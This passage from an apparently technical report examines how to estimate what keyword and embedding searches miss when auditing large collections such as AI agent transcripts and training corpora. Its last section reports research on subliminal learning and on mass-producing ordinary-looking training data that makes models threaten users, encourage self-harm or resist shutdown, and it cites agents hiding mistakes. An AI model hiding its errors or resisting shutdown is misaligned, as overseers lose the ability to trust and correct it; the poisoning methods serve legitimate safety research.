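The improvement leaves more uncertainty about the low-scoring documents. If a sample of 1,000 of them contains nothing relevant, the 95% upper limit on misses among them is still nearly 300,000, three times the limit from a random sample of 3,000 with no relevant documents. A single relevant document among the 1,000 would have counted as 99,000 and raised the estimate from 20,000 to 119,000.

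Poor scores make the weighted estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average provided that every discarded document has a known chance of selection above zero. Excluding low-scoring documents from the sample is a more serious mistake, because the estimate then leaves out every miss among them. Those misses are likely to include the euphemisms and implications that embedding searches handle badly.

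Adding up a classifier's probabilities gives an estimate of how many discarded documents are relevant, without anyone having to read them. If the classifier gives each of 1,000 documents a 2% chance of being relevant, about 20 of them should be. Bron and colleagues describe a rule based on this idea, which requires the probabilities to be accurate on average. Over 100 million documents, an average error of 0.1 percentage points would change the estimate by 100,000. The classifier may well make errors of that size on kinds of document that were not in its training examples.

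### Comparing two searches

A second search can help estimate what the first one missed. Biologists have long used this method, known as *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal numbers. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to a study of fish in 1896 and adapts it to searches of documents.

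Suppose one search finds 400 relevant documents, another finds 300, and 120 appear in both. The first search found 120 of the second's 300, or 40%. If those 300 are typical of all relevant documents, the first search also found 40% of the total, so the total is 400 divided by 0.4, or 1,000. In general, with $A$ and $B$ finds and $M$ in common,

$$N\approx\frac{A\,B}{M}$$

Together the searches found 580 different documents, so about 420 remain. Webster and Kemp derive a slightly different estimate of the number remaining and, more usefully, its standard deviation:

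$$X\approx\frac{(A-M+1)(B-M+1)}{M},\qquad \sigma^2\approx\frac{(A-M+1)(B-M+1)(A+1)(B+1)}{M^2(M-1)}$$

For this example, $X$ is 424 and $\sigma$ is 60, so a reasonable range is 300 to 540 missing documents. The range is much narrower when the searches largely agree. In a medical review that Webster and Kemp examined, one author found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, with 171 in common. Webster and Kemp estimated that the two had missed about four.

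These formulas assume that the two searches are independent and that every relevant document is equally easy to find. Real searches tend to find the same easy documents. In the next table, the true total is still 1,000, but half of the relevant documents are easy to find and half are hard. The two searches are independent within each half.

| Relevant documents | Total | First search finds | Second search finds | Both find |
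|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 350 | 250 | 175 |
| Hard | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 180 |

The searches find 400 and 300 documents as before, but now share 180. The formula gives a total of 667 and a recall of 60% for the first search, although its true recall is 40%. The extra overlap comes from the easy documents, and it makes the formula underestimate how many documents are left.

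Documents that neither search can reach don't affect the calculation. If the collection contained another 1,000 of them, the counts would stay the same, but true recall would fall to 20%. Webster and Kemp give the same warning about groups of documents that are much harder to find than the rest. The standard deviation comes from the same assumptions, so it doesn't cover this error.

More complex models allow for differences between documents, but their estimates can depend heavily on the choice of model. For one medical literature search, *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports an estimate of 82 missing articles from a model that researchers had selected by hand and 127 from an automatic selection procedure.

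A keyword search and an embedding search make a better pair than two keyword searches because their mistakes have less in common, though both can still miss implied meanings. The formula can also err in the opposite direction, overestimating the total and underestimating recall, when the two searches overlap too little. For example, a search for English terms and a search for Chinese terms will share few documents even if each finds nearly everything in its own language.

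The problem disappears if the second list is a random sample of all relevant items. METR's check on OpenAI's keyword search worked because it started from random messages on the agents' message board.

### Plotting finds against depth

When the first stage ranks documents, reviewers can read down the list and plot the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. To estimate what the planned cut-off would discard, they have to continue well past it, which may mean reading thousands of documents for one query.

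A curve that is still rising at the cut-off is good evidence that the first stage keeps too few documents. When Spiesberger and colleagues looked for duplicate programming problems, deeper searches kept finding more of them. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the search has found nearly everything.

The *knee method*, one of the rules that Bron and colleagues describe, turns the shape of the curve into a decision. It picks the point where the curve bends most and compares the rates of finding relevant documents before and after it:

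$$\rho=\frac{R_i/i}{(R_t-R_i+1)/(t-i)}$$

Here $i$ is the number of documents read at the bend, $t$ is the number read so far, and $R_i$ and $R_t$ are the numbers of relevant documents found by those points. The review stops when $\rho$ reaches a threshold, which is 6 once reviewers have found at least 150 relevant documents and higher before that.

Suppose reviewers find 400 relevant documents in the first 2,000 and nine in the next 3,000. Then $\rho$ is 60, and reviewers following the rule would stop. But if the collection contains a million documents and the recent rate of nine in 3,000 continued, nearly 3,000 more relevant documents would remain, and recall would be about 12%. The rate normally continues to fall, but the curve up to that point doesn't show how fast it will fall.

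Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant documents, such as 50 or 200, has the same weakness. According to Bron and colleagues, studies have found that this often leads to low recall or saves little work. A BM25 curve can also flatten because the search has run out of documents that match the query's words, while relevant documents that use different words remain.

### The record from legal searches

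Lawyers have faced this problem for decades because parties to a lawsuit have to find relevant documents in large archives. Blair and Maron (1985) made the best-known measurement in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They studied a corporate lawsuit in which the defence could search nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, with an IBM system called STAIRS.

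Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into keyword queries. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied they had more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests. It averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Precision averaged 79%, so most of what the lawyers saw was relevant, and nothing in the results indicated that most of the relevant documents were missing.

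To find the missing documents, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the discarded set that they expected to contain many relevant documents. Sampling the whole collection would have taken too much reading, because less than 2% of it was relevant to most requests. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. The recall figures are upper limits because the calculation leaves out relevant documents missed outside the sampled parts. This partial check took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

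The missed documents show how differently people describe the same event. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and their queries used that word. People who criticised what had happened called it an accident, but those involved, and perhaps at fault, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting about it opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They spent more than a week tracing one device through five names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

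The 20% figure doesn't apply directly to a modern first stage. The lawyers had to read the results, so the paralegals kept the lists short by requiring several words to occur together. Each added word excludes some relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's illustration, a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each useful term, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. A query that requires five such terms finds 2.8% of the relevant documents ($0.7^{10}$). A first stage that passes on every document with any one of the terms would miss far fewer. The more general lesson is that the lawyers based their confidence on reading only what the search had returned.

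Later tests compared keyword queries with other methods on shared collections. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a series of such tests, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which added a Legal Track in 2006. The track's first collection consisted of scanned documents from real legal disputes (Baron, Lewis and Oard, *TREC-2006 Legal Track Overview*). The TREC guidelines for 2007 gave each team an invented legal complaint, a request for documents, and a keyword query representing the outcome of negotiations between the two sides.

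Tomlinson (2008) compared the negotiated query with alternatives that included the defendant's first proposal, the plaintiff's reply, and searches that ranked documents by their match with the keywords or the text of the request. None had higher average recall than the negotiated query at equal depth. But Avi Arampatzis and colleagues, in an abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* for the same year, reported that keyword and free-text queries seemed to retrieve different relevant documents, and that combining them improved results substantially. A carefully negotiated query can therefore do as well as the alternatives and still miss much of what they find. Comparisons at equal depth also don't show what share of all relevant documents any of the searches found.

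By 2010, courts were ruling on how well such searches work (Oard, Baron and colleagues, *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, 2010). A later case, *In re Biomet*, concerned keyword filtering before a classifier. Hundreds of people had sued Biomet over its hip implants, and the company had to search 19.5 million documents. Keywords cut the collection to 3.9 million documents, and removing duplicates cut it to 2.5 million (US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*, April 2013). A classifier trained on lawyers' decisions then helped select the documents to hand over.

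The plaintiffs argued that the keyword stage had tainted the process, and they asked Biomet to run the classifier on all 19.5 million documents. They also declined an invitation to suggest more search terms, because they didn't know what words Biomet's staff used.

Biomet had sampled the documents that its keywords rejected. With 99% confidence, between 0.55% and 1.33% of them were relevant, compared with between 1.37% and 2.47% of the original collection. Judge Robert Miller concluded that starting again would turn up a "comparatively modest number" of further documents. Doing so would cost Biomet a million dollars or more, on top of a search that already seemed likely to cost between $2 million and $3.25 million. He ruled on the legal question, finding that the likely benefit didn't justify the extra expense, and left open whether a classifier would have been better from the start. The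 plaintiffs could still have the further search if they paid for it.

The order doesn't state recall, but it can be calculated from these percentages. The keywords rejected 15.6 million documents, so they missed between 86,000 and 207,000 relevant ones. The whole collection contained between 267,000 and 482,000 relevant documents. The midpoints of these ranges give a recall of about 61% for the keywords. The most favourable ends give 82%, and the least favourable give 22%. These figures don't count the relevant documents that the classifier missed.

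The discarded set held a large share of the relevant documents because it was four times the size of the kept set, even though only around 1% of its documents were relevant, compared with roughly 2% in the whole collection. A commentary in the National Law Review advises parties not to rely solely on the kind of comparison the court accepted and to aim for a reasonable level of recall. The ruling may still have been right on cost. A safety team could likewise decide that finding the remaining 40% isn't worth the expense, but it first needs an estimate of how much the filter missed.

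### What a search report should state

A reader can judge a two-stage search if its report gives the following information:

- the exact first-stage rule, including terms, match length or cut-off, and the numbers of documents searched and kept
- how many discarded documents reviewers read, how they chose them, and how many were relevant
- the largest number of misses consistent with that sample at a stated confidence, and the lowest recall that follows from it
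- the results of any planted-item test, separately for each kind of wording, with the source of the original items
- for a comparison of two searches, both totals, the overlap, and the kinds of document that both would probably miss
- how often the second stage and the reviewers overlook relevant documents that they do receive
- whether anyone changed the search after seeing the sample, and if so, the results from a fresh one

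## Replacing or widening the keyword stage

When an audit shows that a keyword stage misses too much, a team can search for more words, add another kind of search, enrich the documents, or have a small model read the whole collection. None of these options finds everything, and they cost from almost nothing to more than a million dollars for a large training set.

| Remedy | What it recovers | Main cost | What it still misses |
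|---|---|---|---|
| More words in the query | synonyms and translations that someone thought of | more irrelevant documents for the second stage | implied meanings, unexpected wording |
| An embedding search beside the keyword search | paraphrases, many translations | computing a vector for every piece of text | many implied meanings |
| Descriptions added to each document | properties that the descriptions mention | a model reads everything once | properties that nobody thought to describe |
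| A small model that reads everything | whatever the model recognises | a new pass for each new question | whatever the model fails to recognise |

### Adding words to the query

A language model can list synonyms, euphemisms and translations for every term in a blocklist or BM25 query, and searching for the added terms takes very little extra time. This helps much less with n-gram rules, which need an exact sequence of words. If ten words in a test question each have one plausible synonym, the question has 1,024 versions ($2^{10}$) even with the word order unchanged. A team can search for a few dozen paraphrases and translations of each question, but it will catch only copies that share long runs of words with one of them.

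A language model also doesn't know a collection's private vocabulary, such as the five names for one device in the lawsuit that Blair and Maron studied. CE-QE, the method that Kahirov and colleagues propose, takes its extra words from the collection itself:

1. An embedding search finds passages close in meaning to the query.
2. A cross-encoder scores up to ten of these passages, and the program calculates how much each word contributed to the score.
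3. The program picks up to ten of the words that contributed most.
4. It adds them to the original query and runs BM25.

For the query "side effects of ibuprofen", one passage lists nausea and dizziness. The cross-encoder gives "nausea" a high weight, so BM25 can find a document that mentions ibuprofen and nausea but never uses the phrase "side effects". Older expansion methods take their extra words from BM25's top results, so if those results are wrong, the extra words make the search worse.

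CE-QE raised the share of relevant documents found in BM25's top 100 from 56% to 67% on medical literature about COVID-19, and from 19% to 26% on claims about climate change. It made almost no difference (71% before, 70% after) on a set of factual claims written to resemble the sentences that confirm them. The largest reported gain, from 32% to 47% on questions answered from Wikipedia, is less certain, because BM25 appears to start at 75% in another comparison in the same paper.

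The method needs an embedding of the whole collection, so using it in place of embedding search saves little computation. A team that has already computed the embeddings can pass on the embedding search results directly. Using CE-QE in a combined search raised recall by only another 2.5% on average.

Rewriting a query can help or hurt a search. BM25 did better in the tip-of-the-tongue searches of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues when a small language model turned vague descriptions into keywords. Tchuindjo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite queries for an embedding search, and the share of relevant mathematics problems in the top 100 rose from 40% to 46%. But when the task was to find other passages by the same author, the share of relevant passages fell from 36% to 6%, probably because the rewritten query kept the topic and lost the style. Running the rewritten query alongside the original is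 safer than replacing it.

### Adding an embedding search

A *hybrid search* runs a keyword search and an embedding search on the same collection and combines the results. Several recent studies report recall for each search alone and for the combination. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) covers 3,986 biomedical questions. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) covers searches of a user's old chat messages, with the text prepared in two ways. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) covers three sets of tip-of-the-tongue queries and also merges in a language model's own guesses. The table's last row comes from the older news search by Kuzi and colleagues. The final column gives the net gain as a share of what the keyword search missed.

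| Collection | Results kept per search | Keyword recall | Embedding recall | Combined recall | Share of keyword misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions | 200 | 80.6% | about 83% | 99.3% | 96% |
| Chat history, first version | 200 | 78.8% | 82.7% | 88.5% | 46% |
| Chat history, second version | 200 | 85.9% | 88.8% | 94.1% | 58% |
| Tip of the tongue, set 1 | 1,000 | 45.1% | 47.9% | 50.0% | 9% |
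| Tip of the tongue, set 2 | 1,000 | 45.5% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 21% |
| Tip of the tongue, set 3 | 1,000 | 77.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% | 26% |
| News, 2020 | 1,000 | 53.8% | 10.6% | 55.3% | 3% |

Combining the searches always helped, but by very different amounts. In the biomedical case, the two searches together found 99.3%, which is unusually good. They would have found about 97% if they had missed documents independently, so they almost never missed the same one. In the chat histories, independent misses would have given 96% to 98%, but the searches found less than that because both tended to miss the same messages. A safety team should therefore expect a result closer to the middle of the table, and a lower one if the texts it is looking for only imply what they mean.

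Part of the gain for the chat histories may come from the longer combined list, since two lists of 200 can contain up to 400 different results. But a longer keyword list doesn't necessarily replace the second search. Kuzi and colleagues extended their keyword list from 500 to 2,000 documents per query, and the embedding search still added about 700 relevant documents in total. The embedding search helped most on queries where BM25 did worst, raising recall by 14% for the quarter of queries with the lowest keyword recall and by 0.5% for the quarter with the highest.

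How the program combines the lists also affects recall. A common method, *reciprocal rank fusion*, gives each document the score

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_i \frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_i(d)}$$

where the sum runs over the lists that contain the document and $k$ is a constant, often 60. A document that comes first in the embedding search but doesn't appear in the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.016. A document in 50th place on both lists scores 2/110, or 0.018, and ranks above it. The formula rewards agreement, which is sensible for a web search. For a first stage whose purpose is to catch what keywords miss, it is safer to pass on everything in either list, because a cut-off applied after fusion can remove documents that only the embedding search found.

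### Fallbacks that start only when nothing is found

Some systems try to save money by running the embedding search only when the keyword search returns nothing. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tests this design in a system that answers questions from a knowledge base of 8,146 concepts. The system matches a question's words against concept titles, then gives the matching entries to a language model. O'Hare measured *exposure*, the share of correct answer names that appear in the retrieved text.

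GPT-4.1 successfully rewrote 506 of 510 test questions to keep their meaning but avoid the words in the relevant titles. Mean exposure was 0.964 for the original questions and 0.328 for the rewritten ones, and 326 of the rewritten questions scored below 0.5. The fallback would have started for only two of the 506, because nearly every question shared a word with some title, usually an irrelevant one. BM25 has the same weakness, because a search for "deleted backup" returns a result if even one transcript contains the word "backup".

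Replacing the keyword search with the embedding search on all the rewritten questions raised mean exposure by 0.27, to 0.596. On the 326 questions where the keyword search had failed, the gain was 0.45. These two averages imply that exposure fell by about 0.05 on the other 180 questions, where the keyword search had been working. That loss is a reason to keep both searches, though O'Hare didn't test them together.

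The rewritten questions are deliberately hard, so the fall from 0.964 to 0.328 doesn't predict how often ordinary questions fail. The trigger's failure is more general, because it depends only on how easily a search finds some match. O'Hare suggests using disagreement between the two searches as the trigger instead. But detecting disagreement requires running both searches, so the team may as well keep both sets of results.

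### What it costs to embed a whole corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 graphics processors. That is about 384 processor-hours, or 0.68 gigabytes per hour on each processor. Abdalla and colleagues report a similar speed for a different model, 52.6 documents per second at about 3,000 characters each, or 0.57 gigabytes per hour.

Almost all of the 260 gigabytes came from a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Embedding the full 26 terabytes at the same speed would take about 38,000 processor-hours, or 200 days on eight processors and two days on 800. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, this would cost about $115,000, which is a large expense for an academic group but a small one for a company that trains frontier models. A smaller embedding model would cost less but would probably be less accurate.

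Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computation. The largest embeddings in common research use have 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. If a program cuts the text into pieces of 2,000 characters, the vectors take up four times as much space as the text, or more than 100 terabytes for the full corpus. A contamination check can avoid storing them all by comparing each vector with the test questions as soon as the model produces it, keeping the best matches and deleting the rest. An archive that people will search later with new questions has to keep all the vectors.

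A larger corpus also gives the second stage more to judge. Spiesberger and colleagues took their candidates from the top 0.1% of matches, which in a corpus of 13 billion pieces is 13 million. Judging only a few hundred of them would leave most of that range unexamined, so a deeper search requires the judge to examine more matches.

Embedding only the beginning of each document takes less computation, but it can remove the advantage over keywords. *Are We There Yet?* (Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues, 2022) compared keyword and embedding search on 3 million web documents. On one set of queries, BM25's top 100 contained 58.1% of the relevant documents. An embedding search that covered only the first passage of each document found 55.6%, and one that covered more passages found 61.0%. Its index took up 10 gigabytes, compared with 2.3 for BM25. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that the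 computation needed to produce vectors was the main reason to reject embedding search for the web search they studied. The transcripts of AI agents can run to millions of tokens, so each would need many vectors.

### Queries whose answers only imply the connection

General embedding models often miss documents that only imply what makes them relevant, so Abdalla and colleagues trained OBLIQ-IR, a 3-billion-parameter embedding model, to find them. They had a language model write practice queries that described documents without using their wording. The table shows the share of relevant documents that OBLIQ-IR placed in its top 100 and top 1,000. The last column shows the share that a random draw of 1,000 documents would contain.

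| What the query asks for | Documents | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that imply a certain stance | 72,122 | 34% | 63% | 1.4% |
| Mathematics problems with the same technique | 3,508 | 41% | 87% | 29% |
| Passages by the same author | 10,389 | 44% | 75% | 10% |
| A half-remembered exchange in a US congressional hearing | 213,650 | 31% | 51% | 0.5% |

OBLIQ-IR missed between 13% and 49% of the relevant documents, even with 1,000 candidates per query. The 13% result is the least impressive, because 1,000 documents are more than a quarter of that collection. The test also favoured the model, because its training queries came from the same collections as the test queries and were of the same types. A team with a new collection would have to repeat the training on it to expect similar recall.

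Training helped a great deal with the congressional hearings, where BM25's top 100 contained the right passage for only 1.6% of queries. It didn't help with finding conversations in which an assistant made a particular kind of error, the task that most resembles a safety investigation. OBLIQ-IR's top 100 contained about 4% of the relevant conversations, and every variation of the training data the researchers tried made the ranking worse. In Tchuindjo and colleagues' tests, the strongest general embedding model found 13% and BM25 found 0.3%. These figures are rough because there were only 40 queries, but all three are very low. The errors are often conflicts between messages many turns apart, which a single vector for the whole conversation may not capture.

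Sending more candidates to the ranker didn't improve the final results. When Abdalla and colleagues gave their language-model ranker the top 200 documents instead of the top 100, the ranking got slightly worse for mathematics and stayed about the same for tweets.

### A mathematical limit on single vectors

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that embeddings with a fixed number of dimensions can't support every possible search. Suppose a collection has $n$ documents, represented by unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ in $d$ dimensions. For every set of $k$ documents, we want some unit query vector to score all $k$ at least $2\gamma$ above all the others.

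Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with query vectors $u_S$ and $u_T$. Some document $i$ is in $S$ but not $T$, and some document $j$ is in $T$ but not $S$. The first query has to score $i$ above $j$ by $2\gamma$, and the second has to do the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives

$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so $u_S$ and $u_T$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Every set of $k$ documents therefore needs its own query vector, at a distance of at least $2\gamma$ from all the others. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around these vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes limits how many there can be:

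$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the minimum number of dimensions is:

| Documents | Every set of 2 | Every set of 100 | Every set of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 809 | 7,137 |

Large search systems often use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, so they can't return every possible set of 1,000 documents from a large collection. Almost all of those sets are arbitrary groups that nobody would ask for, so this limit doesn't imply that the systems fail on useful queries. The theorem also requires the chosen documents to outrank all the others, while a first stage only needs to include them somewhere on a longer list, which is easier. Weller and colleagues leave open the case where some errors are tolerated.

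Their experiment gives a more practical reason for caution. They wrote 50,000 short profiles, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two right answers. The embedding models they tested struggled to place even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. The theorem can't explain this failure, since it requires only about nine dimensions for sets of two from 50,000 documents, and the models had at least 1,024. More likely, the models compress a list of nearly 50 unrelated facts into a vector that no longer represents each one clearly. Agent transcripts and long web pages also cover many unrelated things.

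The same study shows why BM25 isn't a full replacement. In a smaller version with 46 profiles, the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the score of Qwen3, one of the embedding models, fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 profiles at once, answered every question correctly in the version without synonyms.

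### Exact names and the case for keeping keywords

Keyword search is strongest on names, numbers and code. Kahirov and colleagues warn that an embedding model may treat Apple the company and apple the fruit as nearly the same. A long identifier, such as the storage address in METR's investigation, has no meaning for an embedding to represent, but a keyword index finds it immediately.

Evidence from web search suggests training can correct much of this weakness. Hofstätter and colleagues compared BM25 with embedding search on almost 49,000 queries and found that embedding search did better even on queries with very rare words. An embedding model that had not been trained for search returned a top result that shared no word fragment with the query in 46.5% of cases. After good training, this happened for only 37 queries, and human judges considered 62% of those results relevant. But the model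 had trained on queries of the same kind as the test queries. Names in a private archive of agent transcripts may look very different from anything in the model's training data.

In some collections, keyword search misses little that embeddings would find. *Hybrid Retrieval for Government Scheme Search in English and Marathi* (2026) reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.864 for BM25 and at most 0.663 for embeddings alone. Combining BM25 with one embedding model raised recall from 94.6% to 95.0%, and combining it with another didn't raise recall. A team should therefore estimate what its keyword stage misses before adding embeddings.

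Keyword search is also fast, and its results are easier for other people to verify. O'Hare's title search took a median of 2 milliseconds and used no model. Anyone who runs a published term list or n-gram rule on the same text gets the same matches and can see which words caused each one. Repeating an embedding search requires the same version of the model, which its owner may have withdrawn, and the approximate methods used to speed up the search can change which documents it returns.

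### Having a model read everything

The cost of having a small model read every document depends mainly on the size of the collection. The half-million conversations that Tchuindjo and colleagues screened average 4,161 characters each, so they contain about 530 million tokens in total. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, reading them all would cost about $100. The 26-terabyte training corpus contains about 6.5 trillion tokens, so one pass would cost $1.3 million, roughly eleven times the estimate for embedding it. At that scale, a small trained classifier, like the ones O'Brien's and Anthropic's teams used to filter training data, would be much cheaper than a language model.

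Each pass covers only the questions the team chose in advance. With an embedding index, the team can search for something new without another pass over the collection, but the results are less reliable. Tchuindjo and colleagues tried a compromise. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe every document in the mathematics collection before it saw any query, then searched the descriptions by embedding. The ranking score (a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top) rose from 0.098 to 0.138. It reached 0.276 when they instead searched the descriptions they had used to build the benchmark. General descriptions therefore gave less than a quarter of the improvement available to someone who knew in advance what the queries would be about.

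An older version of this idea, called DocT5Query, improves the keyword index by predicting questions that each document might answer and adding their words to the document. In Hofstätter and colleagues' tests, this raised BM25's recall from 58.1% to 59.9% on one set of queries and from 70.6% to 75.9% on another, and the index hardly grew. But preparing a collection of 9 million short passages took more than 13 days.

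### Choosing for one archive

Suppose a safety team has a million agent transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, or about 80 gigabytes of text. It has $1,500 to find every case in which an agent hid a mistake. At the prices assumed above, having a small model read every transcript would cost $4,000, or 0.4 cents each. Embedding them would take about 118 processor-hours and cost $350, while the keyword search would cost almost nothing.

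Suppose also that 1,000 transcripts are relevant. The keyword search returns 50,000 transcripts, including 400 of the relevant ones. The embedding search adds another 200,000, including 300 more relevant ones. For simplicity, assume that the model recognises every relevant transcript it reads.

| Plan | Transcripts read | Cost | Relevant transcripts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 50,000 | $200 | 400 |
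| Random selection | 375,000 | $1,500 | about 375 |
| Keywords and embeddings | 250,000 | $1,350 | 700 |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | $4,000 | 1,000 |

Within the budget, the combined search finds the most. It also leaves $150, enough to read 37,500 of the 750,000 discarded transcripts, or one in 20. That sample would contain about 15 relevant transcripts, which would suggest that the two searches missed about 300. The 95% confidence interval would be about 170 to 500 misses, which would put the recall of the combined search between 59% and 81%.

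The team could then decide whether to ask for more money. Reading the remaining 712,500 transcripts would cost $2,850 and find about 285 more cases, at $10 each, compared with about $2 each for the combined search. For a study of common mistakes, the team could reasonably stop. If a single missed case might be a serious incident, $2,850 is a small price. A team that has only this one question and expects to need every case should skip both searches and read every transcript at the start for $4,000, because running the searches and then reading the rest costs $4,350.

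## Training data whose effect does not show in its content

Reading every document works only if the reader can tell which ones matter. Misbehaviour in an agent transcript is usually visible in the text. But training data can change a model's behaviour without describing or demonstrating that behaviour, and in that case searching by meaning works no better than searching by keyword.

### Subliminal learning

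In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the basic experiment. A *teacher* model receives an instruction, such as to love cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

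Hardly any content filter could be stricter than this one, but Cloud and colleagues still found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. They found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation that Cloud's group gave: if both models start from the same parameters, training on the teacher's outputs pulls the student towards the teacher. A simplified version takes a few lines. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount $a$ from the student's. For some input, let $J$ be the table of rates at which each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Ja$. One training step of size $\eta$ to reduce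 the squared difference moves the student by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a\cdot\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\lVert Ja\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

To this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different table of rates, and nothing guarantees the sign. (The argument concerns the overall direction. It doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait.)

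A shared starting point helps a lot, but it isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many small Pythia models (160 million parameters) as students and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
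| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

In every row, far more students succeeded than chance would produce, and some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture. But a median gain of under one point is much less worrying than one of 35 points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training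 was 8.9%.

The title of that paper is probably too strong, since Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a Pythia model. Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student could already count letters a little, so the training strengthened an existing skill.

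The data may still carry a detectable signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies. The new lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, so what carries it seems to differ between models. An auditor would see from a frequency table that the numbers are unusual, but not that they have anything to do with cats.

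Methods that use a model to analyse the data can do better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes one that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from the data, even for students that barely changed. The data can therefore contain the trait even when training on it has little effect on the student.

### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

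Cloud and colleagues had passed on both preferences and misaligned behaviour, using numbers, code and written reasoning. But lists of numbers stand out in an assistant's training set, and researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with hidden effects of any kind. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for more. They looked for sets of about 150 questions and answers that resemble normal assistant data but make a model show one of eight behaviours, including encouraging self-harm, threatening the user, resisting shutdown and answering like someone from the nineteenth century.

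Each behaviour had a list of 7 to 45 forbidden terms. Three of the four search methods deleted any example that contained one, and the fourth only told the language models that wrote the data to avoid them. The searches produced 6,575 datasets that passed the tests, at least 517 for each behaviour. The three methods that enforced the list produced 4,340 of the 6,575.

The effects were often modest. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. Among candidates from the method that only gave instructions, the average score was between 0.16 and 0.22 for five behaviours and between 0.01 and 0.04 for the other three. The searches used one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers also tried the datasets on five other Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. Among the datasets whose effects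 were hardest to predict, 53% did.

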